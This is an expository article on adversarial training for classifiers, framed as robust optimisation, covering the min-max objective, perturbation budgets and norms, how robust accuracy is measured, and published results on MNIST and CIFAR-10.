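# Adversarial training as robust optimisation, and how robustness is measured in models trained for accuracy or likelihood

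## Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. The model learns from examples that an algorithm has changed, within stated limits, to make the model's errors as bad as possible. Interest in the method grew after researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores would misread pictures with alterations that a person could hardly see. The method aims to produce robustness, which researchers can measure in any model, including one designed without attacks in mind.

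### Standard training

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. The numbers inside it that determine the label are its parameters, written together as θ. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a small example with four-pixel images and three labels (cat, chicken and dog). Each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the weights and constants are the parameters. With 28 × 28 images and ten labels, there are 7,840 weights and 10 constants. A neural network stacks several layers of such sums, with a nonlinear function between layers.

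Suppose the scores for one image are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The classifier predicts "chicken".

Training means choosing θ, which requires a loss, a number that is large when the answer is bad. The obvious choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cho (2025), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, explains that nobody trains on this loss directly because a tiny change to θ almost never flips an answer, so the loss stays flat and can't be used to tell which way to move θ. Practitioners therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label.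 For the image above, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the correct label is chicken, and about 2.30 if it is dog.

Standard training then looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the N collected examples:

minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ L(θ, xₙ, yₙ)

Here xₙ is an input, yₙ its correct label and L the loss. Statisticians call this problem empirical risk minimisation. In practice, stochastic gradient descent reduces the loss by computing its gradient on a small random batch of examples, moving θ a small step against that gradient, and repeating.

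Minimising cross-entropy on the training set is the same as maximising likelihood. The likelihood of the training labels is the product of the probabilities the model gives them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. The same applies to language models, where the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. So a model "trained for accuracy" has usually been trained in much the same way as one "trained for likelihood", by minimising cross-entropy, even though people report its accuracy afterwards.

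The sum above includes the loss only at the training inputs, so an image that differs from xₙ by a faint change to every pixel contributes no term unless it is also in the training set. But the loss can be differentiated with respect to inputs as well as parameters. Cho's lecture notes mention, as a step towards explaining how networks compute gradients, that one can hold θ fixed and follow the gradient with respect to x, changing the loss by editing the image. An attacker can use this same method to construct adversarial examples.

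### How adversarial examples came to light

An adversarial example is a natural-looking input made by slightly changing a real one so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses a typical illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to the human eye.

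That paper credits the first observation to work on deep networks from 2013. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) dispute this date and trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the first observation. Evading classifiers was an established topic in computer security well before 2013, but the work that year showed that deep image networks can also be fooled, with changes too small to see.

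Two groups developed gradient-based attacks in parallel, for different reasons. Biggio, Corona and colleagues were studying security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting structural keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's parameters and had to train a substitute classifier on 100 samples.

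Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these experiments because their output was nearly flat far from the boundary, which stalled the gradient search. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it evaded the networks far more often. Biggio and Roli describe a similar case involving another nonlinear PDF detector, from 2013. When its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked it, only 0.025% of malicious files evaded detection, which they took as a sign of real robustness. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and they later used the gradient method to break nonlinear detectors.

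In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, with no attacker in mind, and expected visible changes to the object or the background. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified, which they called an "adversarial example". In one set, the altered photographs showed quite different things, and the network AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich".

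Their experiments on MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, show that small, deliberately chosen perturbations can do more damage than larger random ones. One small network had a test error of 1.64%. Chosen perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor measure of robustness to deliberately chosen perturbations.

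*Intriguing properties* already reported adversarial examples for linear classifiers, so depth is not the cause either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) criticised the continuing tendency to treat the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks.

### One network, two scores

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary convolutional network, with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer, on MNIST in the standard way. It classified 99.2% of the evaluation images correctly. They then changed the images but not the network, using a single step that shifts each pixel by up to 0.3 in whichever direction raises the loss. Accuracy fell to 6.4%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

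A shift of 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white, so a person would notice the grey speckle but still read the digit. To compare such results, we need a way to specify how much the attacker may change the image.

Write the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original, as δ, with one entry δᵢ per pixel value. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

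- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A limit on it lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by a little.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, √(Σ δᵢ²). A limit on it fixes a total, which the attacker may spread thinly or spend on a few pixels.

The limit on the size of the change is called the budget, ε. The MNIST attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. ε is only meaningful with its norm, because the same change can have different sizes in different norms. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by 0.3, the change has size 0.3 in ℓ∞ but 0.3 × √784, or 8.4, in ℓ2.

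Researchers commonly use a budget of 8/255 for colour images. Image files store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and researchers often divide these by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each whole number change by at most 8 in either direction, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Mądry and colleagues use the undivided scale and write the same budget as ε = 8.

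### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box attacker in between, who knows roughly what kind of model it is and trains a substitute on similar data. They also point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the training data, since anyone attacking an animal classifier can safely assume it was trained on pictures of animals.

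Attacks through a substitute model work because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, though how often they do varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built for one MNIST model on their other models, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of models.

Measured robustness depends on what the attacker knows about the network. Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps to attack one of their adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack cut accuracy to 50.0% when they had access to the network itself, but only to 64.2% when they made the examples on a separately trained copy. Anyone quoting a robustness figure should therefore say which attacker it refers to.

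### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the matching error rates as

R(f) = P[f(X) ≠ Y]

R_rob(f) = P[there is an allowed δ with f(X + δ) ≠ Y]

and each accuracy is one minus the corresponding rate. Leaving the image alone is always an allowed choice, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

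Robust accuracy requires a correct answer under every perturbation in the set, but the set is a continuum, so an attack can try only some of them. If the attack finds a perturbation that causes an error, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a better attack still might. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the 6.4% above means "at most 6.4%". A weaker attack can give a looser bound. Mądry and colleagues also trained an MNIST network adversarially, and it scored 95.6% under the one-step attack but 89.3% under their strongest one, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts per image.

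### Two questions

What quantity training minimised and how the finished model behaves under attack are different questions, and much confusion comes from answering one with the other. The training procedure answers the first, but answering the second requires holding the model's parameters fixed and searching around its inputs.

In softmax regression, the likelihood of the training labels can rise without any change in the model's robustness. Dive into Deep Learning notes that if a linear classifier already labels every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights and constants by 10 lowers the cross-entropy loss, because the model grows more confident, but leaves the boundary between the classes where it was. The same perturbations therefore fool the model before and after the scaling.

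Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without an adversary, and tested each with and without one. They did this for a narrow network and for one with layers ten times as wide. The attack took 20 gradient steps with full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard training | 92.7% | 0.8% |
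| Narrow, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide, standard training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

An ordinary benchmark reports the clean accuracy of a model with standard training. The wide network with standard training is about 8 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on clean images, but 42 points less accurate under attack. The 2013 discoveries came from testing models with standard training under attack. Such a test changes no parameters, so it is not adversarial training. Adversarial training does not by itself make a model robust, since the better of the two adversarially trained networks still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

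## The min-max objective

Standard training adds up the loss at the training inputs themselves. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each input with the highest loss that an adversary could cause by changing that input within stated limits. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. S is the set of all perturbations the adversary can choose from. For images, it often consists of all δ whose entries lie between −ε and ε. E denotes the average over the data distribution, the process that generates both training and test examples. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so training uses the average over the N collected examples.

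The formula nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner maximisation holds θ fixed and searches for the δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation searches for the θ that makes the average of these maximum losses as small as possible. This average is called the robust loss.

Because the maximum is inside the average, the adversary chooses a separate δ for each example after seeing the input and its label. An adversary who had to add the same δ to every example could never raise the average loss more, and would usually raise it less. The label y stays the same when x changes, which assumes that no perturbation in S changes the correct answer. If S contains only δ = 0, the objective reduces to standard training.

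### Why the adversary moves second

The order of the minimum and the maximum determines who chooses first. In the min-max objective, the developer chooses a model, and the adversary then chooses the perturbation that maximises that model's loss. Suppose there are two models and two perturbations. Perturbation 1 fools only model 1, perturbation 2 fools only model 2, and the loss is 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise. The adversary can fool whichever model the developer chooses, so the min-max loss is 1. If the adversary had to choose first, the developer could pick the model that withstands the chosen perturbation, and the loss would be 0.

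That order fits how people use trained models. A developer fixes the parameters and releases the model, and a white-box attacker can then search it for a weakness. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the standard textbook of the field the objective comes from, assumes the same order for decisions in general, with the decision-maker having to settle on definite numbers before the actual data "reveals itself".

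In practice, training alternates: the adversary attacks the current parameters, then the developer updates them. The two-model game has no stable pair of choices, so this alternation would cycle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* proves that alternating best replies may fail to converge even when a stable pair exists. The proof concerns a simple linear classifier whose game has exactly one Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by deviating alone) in which neither side randomises. The classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

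### Fixed perturbations and random noise

The experiments in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used new adversarial examples throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the model, because the worst-case images change as the parameters change. A simpler defence would be to attack a finished model once, add the altered images to the training data and train again. But the adversary would then choose its images before the new parameters were set. The model would only have to cope with the images that were worst for its old parameters, while a later attacker would search for the worst ones for its new parameters.

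Training on random noise replaces the maximum over δ with an average. Most random changes do little harm, so the average loss can be low while the maximum is high. The same paper compared the two methods on MNIST, using a maxout network (a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums). After standard training, the network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by a single gradient step with ε = 0.25. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples reduced this to 17.9%. Training with random noise made little difference. The error rate was 86.2% with noise that moved every pixel by exactly ε in a random direction, and 90.4% with noise spread evenly between −ε and ε. The test used the same one-step attack as the adversarial training, so 17.9% may understate the adversarially trained network's worst-case error, but a stronger attack could not have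 lowered the error rates of the networks trained with noise.

### From Wald to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considered how to act without knowing the probability distribution behind the data. In one of his examples, an inspector tests a sample from a batch of goods and then accepts or rejects the whole batch, without knowing what proportion is defective. A decision rule's risk under a given distribution is its expected loss, including the cost of testing, if that distribution is the true one. A minimax rule minimises the highest risk over all the distributions that might be true. Wald thought such a rule reasonable when the experimenter has no prior probabilities for the candidate distributions.

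Wald also showed that such a problem can be treated as a two-player game in John von Neumann's sense. In Wald's version, each player chooses "in complete ignorance of the other" and may choose at random, whereas in adversarial training the adversary chooses after the model's parameters are set. A developer who could secretly toss a coin to choose between the two models above would hold the expected loss to 0.5, whatever the adversary did, but releasing one fixed set of parameters removes that protection.

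Robust optimisation extended worst-case reasoning to engineering and planning problems with imprecise data. Ben-Tal and colleagues open their book with a standard test problem that has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients are measurements or forecasts, such as −15.79081, which nobody could know to that many digits. The optimal solution for the coefficients as written can violate one constraint by 450% of the required value if the true coefficients differ by as little as 0.1%. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution violated the constraint half of the time, with a mean violation of 125%.

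They define an uncertainty set, containing all the data values to be guarded against, and look for the solution with the best worst case over that set. They call this problem the robust counterpart of the original. Adversarial training has the same form, with S as the uncertainty set and θ as the solution. In the book's collection of test problems, protection against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%. Image classifiers have lost much more performance, with the wide CIFAR-10 network losing about 8 points of clean accuracy. Random errors mostly leave image classifiers unharmed, though they were ruinous in the planning problem.

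Two groups applied robust optimisation to neural networks in November 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) proposed taking the largest loss within a given distance of each training example and minimising the sum of these losses over all functions the network can express. They noted that if the loss counts errors, this objective is the misclassification rate under attack. Earlier training schemes had mixed perturbed examples into the data as a heuristic, and Huang and colleagues objected that no theory showed the resulting classifiers to be robust.

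Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived nearly the same formula from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training example. They argued that the existing heuristics were special cases of it. The one-step attack, for example, solves the inner maximisation with the loss replaced by its linear approximation around x. Their procedure updates θ using only perturbed versions of the training images.

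Mądry and colleagues (2017) kept the formula but began with the guarantee they wanted, which they set by specifying S. They then treated every attack as an attempt at the inner maximisation and every training scheme as an attempt at the outer minimisation. They also disputed the earlier view that the inner problem was too hard for anything better than a one-step approximation, and solved it with many gradient steps from random starting points.

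### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a short, exact solution. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and predicts the class that matches the sign of the score. The margin is the product of the label and the score, y(w·x + b). It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

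Adding δ to the input changes the margin to

y(w·x + b) + y·Σ wᵢδᵢ

The adversary wants this to be as low as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each δᵢ occurs in only one term of the sum, so the adversary can deal with the terms one at a time. The lowest value of y·wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the adversary reaches by moving xᵢ the full distance ε in the direction that hurts. Adding up these values gives

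worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute values |wᵢ|. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a label of +1 and ε = 0.1, the adversary changes the three inputs by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, and the margin falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The usual surrogate losses rise as the margin falls, so the perturbation with the lowest margin also has the highest loss. The maximum then disappears from the objective. For logistic regression, which is softmax regression with two classes, what remains is

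minimise over w and b: E[ log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))) ]

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* derived this form in 2014, and Huang and colleagues point out that their objective reduces to it in the linear case.

The formula also explains why a chosen perturbation does more damage than a random one. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has a weight of size 0.01, an adversary with ε = 0.25 can lower the margin by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. If each pixel instead moves by 0.25 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the margin typically changes by 0.25 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.07. The chosen perturbation changes the margin 28 times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst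 perturbation at ε = 0.25.

Other budgets lead to other norms of w. With an ℓ2 budget, the adversary does best by moving x straight towards the boundary, which reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. In general, the penalty is the dual norm of w, which Huang and colleagues define as the largest value of w·δ when δ has size 1.

### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose the label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and compare two classifiers. Classifier A predicts the sign of one feature, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Classifier B predicts the sign of the average of 100 other features, each weakly predictive on its own. Given y, these features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.2y and variance 1.

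A is right 95% of the time. For B, averaging leaves the mean at 0.2y and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. B errs only when the average is more than two standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.3. A's feature can fall from 1 to 0.7 but keeps its sign, so A's accuracy stays at 95%. The adversary lowers each of B's features by 0.3 when the label is +1 and raises it by 0.3 when the label is −1, which moves the mean of the average from 0.2y to −0.1y. B is then right only when the average differs from its new mean by at least one standard deviation in the direction of the correct label, which happens 15.9% of the time.

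| | Clean inputs | Each feature moved by 0.3 at random | Worst case, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Classifier B | 97.7% | 97.2% | 15.9% |

Minimising the ordinary error rate selects B, while minimising the robust error rate selects A. Under random noise of the same size, the ordinary objective would still select B. B loses its lead at about ε = 0.036, far below the budget of 0.3, and by ε = 0.2 its accuracy is no better than a coin toss.

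A has one weight of 1 and B has 100 weights of 0.01, so ‖w‖₁ is 1 for both and, by the linear formula, the adversary takes 0.3 off both margins. When A is right, its margin falls from 1 to 0.7 and its prediction stays correct, whereas B's average margin falls from 0.2 to −0.1. B is highly accurate because it combines many weak features, and an ℓ∞ adversary can reverse all of them at once. An ℓ2 budget of 0.3 would take only 0.03 off B's margin and leave its accuracy at 95.5%, still ahead of A, so the reversal in ranking depends on the perturbation set. Later theorems generalise the example.

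### Robust training as regularisation

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty in L1 weight decay, a common form of regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage extreme parameters, and in L1 weight decay that penalty is λ‖w‖₁ for some constant λ. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, inside the loss.

The logistic loss is almost flat when the classifier gets an example right by a wide margin. A small increase in ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss by half that increase at a worst-case margin of 0, but by less than a hundredth of it at a worst-case margin of 5. The adversarial penalty therefore fades on examples with a wide worst-case margin, while the weight-decay penalty does not. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls weight decay the more "worst case" of the two for this reason. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave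 good results for maxout networks, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left them stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit.

For some regression problems, the correspondence between robustness and regularisation is exact. Shaham and colleagues recall a result about fitting numbers y with a linear model Xw, where X is the table of inputs and an adversary may add to it any table Δ of size at most γ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The worst-case length of the error vector is ‖Xw − y‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂, and minimising this is a form of ridge regression, a standard regularised method. The second term appears because Δw can be any vector of length up to γ‖w‖₂, and the adversary does best by pointing it in the same direction as the existing error. The lasso (least squares with an ℓ1 penalty)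 and the support vector machine can also be interpreted as solving worst-case problems, so people who used these methods were already guarding against a worst case, usually without intending to.

Robust training can be redundant. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, studied linear classifiers on training data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. On such data, gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss is known to converge towards the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. Salehi and Hassibi proved that gradient descent on the robust loss converges towards the same boundary if every example has the same ℓ2 budget and that budget is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The two classifiers' weights then differ only in scale, so they give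 identical answers.

The result holds only in the limit, and convergence is extremely slow. Salehi and Hassibi ran their illustration for 10¹³ steps. The result also requires every example to have the same budget. If budgets differ, the robust boundary lies further from the examples that the adversary can move most. The result also doesn't cover classifiers A and B, whose adversary has an ℓ∞ budget and whose classes overlap.

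Linear models are a narrow class, and recent mathematical work has gone to the opposite extreme by allowing any function at all as the classifier. In this nonparametric setting, with two classes and a loss that counts errors, regularisation reappears in geometric form. An adversary can make a classifier err on an example either because it errs already, or because it is right but some point within distance ε gets the other label. So

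robust error = clean error + share of examples that are right but can be flipped

For classifier B at ε = 0.3, the first term is about 2% and the second is about 82%. The second term measures how much data lies close to the decision boundary, so minimising the sum penalises boundaries that are long or pass through regions with a lot of data.

*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that made this precise. The theorem allows the classifier's output u(x) to be any number from 0 to 1 and extends the second term to such functions. For an example of class 0, the term is the highest value of u within distance ε, minus u(x). For class 1, it is u(x) minus the lowest value of u within that distance. The average of these differences, divided by ε, is the adversarial total variation. The theorem shows that minimising clean error plus ε times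 the adversarial total variation is a convex problem, and that its solutions yield optimal robust classifiers.

Convex problems are usually tractable, but the maximum puts kinks in the objective where ordinary gradients do not exist. Bungert and Schmitt handle these through duality. They let the adversary choose, for each x, a probability distribution over the points within ε of it instead of a single point. This leaves the worst case unchanged, because an average of u can't exceed its maximum and the distribution can sit entirely on the worst point. But for any fixed choice of distributions, the penalty is linear in u. When u is continuous, this lets them describe the generalised gradients at the kinks exactly. For functions that are only bounded, the best distributions usually do not exist, and the description is less explicit. The result may lead to new algorithms of the kind already used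 to remove noise from images. Training a neural network is still not convex, because the objective is convex in the function u, and the network's output depends on θ in a complicated way.

### A budget for the whole distribution

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary replace the whole data distribution with a nearby one, which is closer to Wald's original problem. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of moving the examples of one distribution until they form the other. Mądry's formula gives every example the same limit, but here only the average cost is limited, so the adversary can move some examples further than others. If the cost is the squared distance, moving every image by 0.1 has the same average cost as moving one image in a hundred by 1. Sinha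 and colleagues then replace the strict limit with a penalty weighted by γ, so the inner problem is to maximise L(θ, z) − γ·c(z, x) over z, where c is the cost of moving x to z. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is high enough, this function has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. They can therefore prove that training converges to a point where the gradient vanishes, and can compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss over nearby distributions. However, a high γ makes the adversary weak, so the theory covers only "small to moderate" robustness. It also excludes networks built from the ReLU function, which is not smooth at zero.

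### What a small robust loss guarantees

A small robust loss means that, for most inputs from the data distribution, no allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify the input. This guarantee covers attacks that have not been invented yet, because the maximum is taken over every perturbation in S. When a model misclassifies an input, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the adversary can cause an error on a share p of inputs, the robust loss is therefore at least 0.69p. For example, a robust loss of 0.05 means that the adversary can succeed on at most about 7% of inputs. A high robust loss does not show that the adversary can succeed often, because a model can classify every perturbed input correctly but with low confidence.

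Mądry and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on how low the robust loss gets. Solving the optimisation problem is not enough, since even the best parameters may leave that loss high.

The bound also requires the true maximum, which an attack may fail to find. Mądry and colleagues cite Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 using a one-step attack. With pixels between 0 and 1, any budget above 0.5 lets an adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

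The robust loss is an average over the data distribution, so a low value does not guarantee robustness on any particular input. A robust error of 1% could come entirely from one rare kind of image. A low average over the training examples is a weaker guarantee, because a network may fit those examples closely and do worse on new ones. Neither average applies to inputs that come from a different source than the data.

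The guarantee also does not extend beyond S. Ben-Tal and colleagues state this limit as an assumption of their whole method, under which the decision-maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data falls inside the uncertainty set. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues remained largely robust at every budget up to the 0.3 used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

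## What the perturbation set covers and omits

The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in S, so the choice of S determines what "robust" means. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to contain the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, but they used an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε. They left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

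### Why researchers use norm balls

Ideally, an adversarial example would be any input built so that the model's answer is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses an oracle, in practice a group of people, to give the right answer for any image. This definition covers every kind of adversarial example, but training on it would mean asking people to label millions of altered images.

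A norm ball replaces the people with arithmetic. To check whether an altered image is allowed, one subtracts the original and measures the difference. To keep an ℓ∞ attack within its budget, a program clips each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε. The boundary is exact enough for proofs about every image inside it, and laboratories that use the same norm, budget and attack can compare their results. The leaderboard RobustBench, for example, ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.)

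Robustness within a small norm ball is also a good minimum requirement. A model that fails because of changes nobody can see has a fault, whatever else it does well. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the model behaves outside the ball.

### Larger budgets

Tramèr and colleagues note that the MNIST network Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3 has very little robustness at ε = 0.4. The network's first layer suggests why. Only three of its 32 filters do anything, and each of them outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. As long as ε is below a filter's threshold, an attacker can't brighten a black pixel enough to change the filter's output. Once ε passes the threshold, the attacker can raise the output above zero across the whole background. The network learned these filters through adversarial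 training. When Mądry and colleagues instead built similar features in by hand and trained without an adversary, a simple attack fooled the resulting models on every test image.

The decline is more gradual on colour photographs. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at five ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version at all five budgets with 20 gradient steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

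| Training budget | Clean images | Attack at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

With one narrow exception, at 4/255, the best network at each test budget is the one trained at that budget. Training against a strong attacker therefore lowers accuracy against a weak one, and which network is most robust depends on the budget. Hou and Liu address this with a network that takes the expected budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal features accordingly. It scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255, about as good as the best network trained at a single budget in each case, but the user has to supply the budget.

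### Other norms

Balls in different norms can overlap without either containing the other. On MNIST, an ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, since √4 = 2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 doesn't allow even one such change, although it allows far more change in total because every pixel can change by up to 0.3. Training on the ℓ∞ ball therefore does not guarantee robustness to the four-pixel change.

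Mądry and colleagues also tested their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network with ℓ2 attacks and reported quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5, where the changes are large enough to confuse people. This result did not hold up when Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network of the same design on the same ℓ∞ ball and attacked it with a wider range of methods, some of which use no gradients. Their network kept 90.3% accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but only 13.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 2. At an ℓ1 budget of 10, which limits the sum of all the changes and is enough to turn ten black pixels white, it kept 4.2%.

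Maini and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial inputs that do exist. They found that this masking was associated with the thresholding filters. A filter's output is flat below its threshold, so its gradient there is zero even when a larger change to the input would change the model's answer. An attack that tries larger changes directly can still find these adversarial inputs.

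### Several norms at once

An obvious response is to train on several balls together. Maini and colleagues take the inner maximum over their union:

minimise over θ: Σ max over δ in S∞ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₁ of L(θ, xₙ + δ, yₙ)

Each of the three norms has its own perturbation ball, with its own budget. MAX and AVG are two of the three methods compared for approximating the maximum loss across these balls. MAX attacks each image separately in every norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. AVG trains on all the results, which lowers the sum of the three maxima instead of the largest one.

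Their own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation in steps, each of which can use a different norm. From the current perturbation, it tries one step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step concentrates on a few pixels. MSD projects each candidate back into the ball for its norm, keeps the one with the highest loss, and repeats from there. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

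| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞, ε = 0.03 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

An image counts towards the last column only if the network withstands every attack on it, so that figure can't exceed the lowest of the three before it. MSD is within a point of this limit. Compared with training on the ℓ∞ ball alone, it triples accuracy on the union while losing only about 3 points of ℓ∞ accuracy and 2 of clean accuracy.

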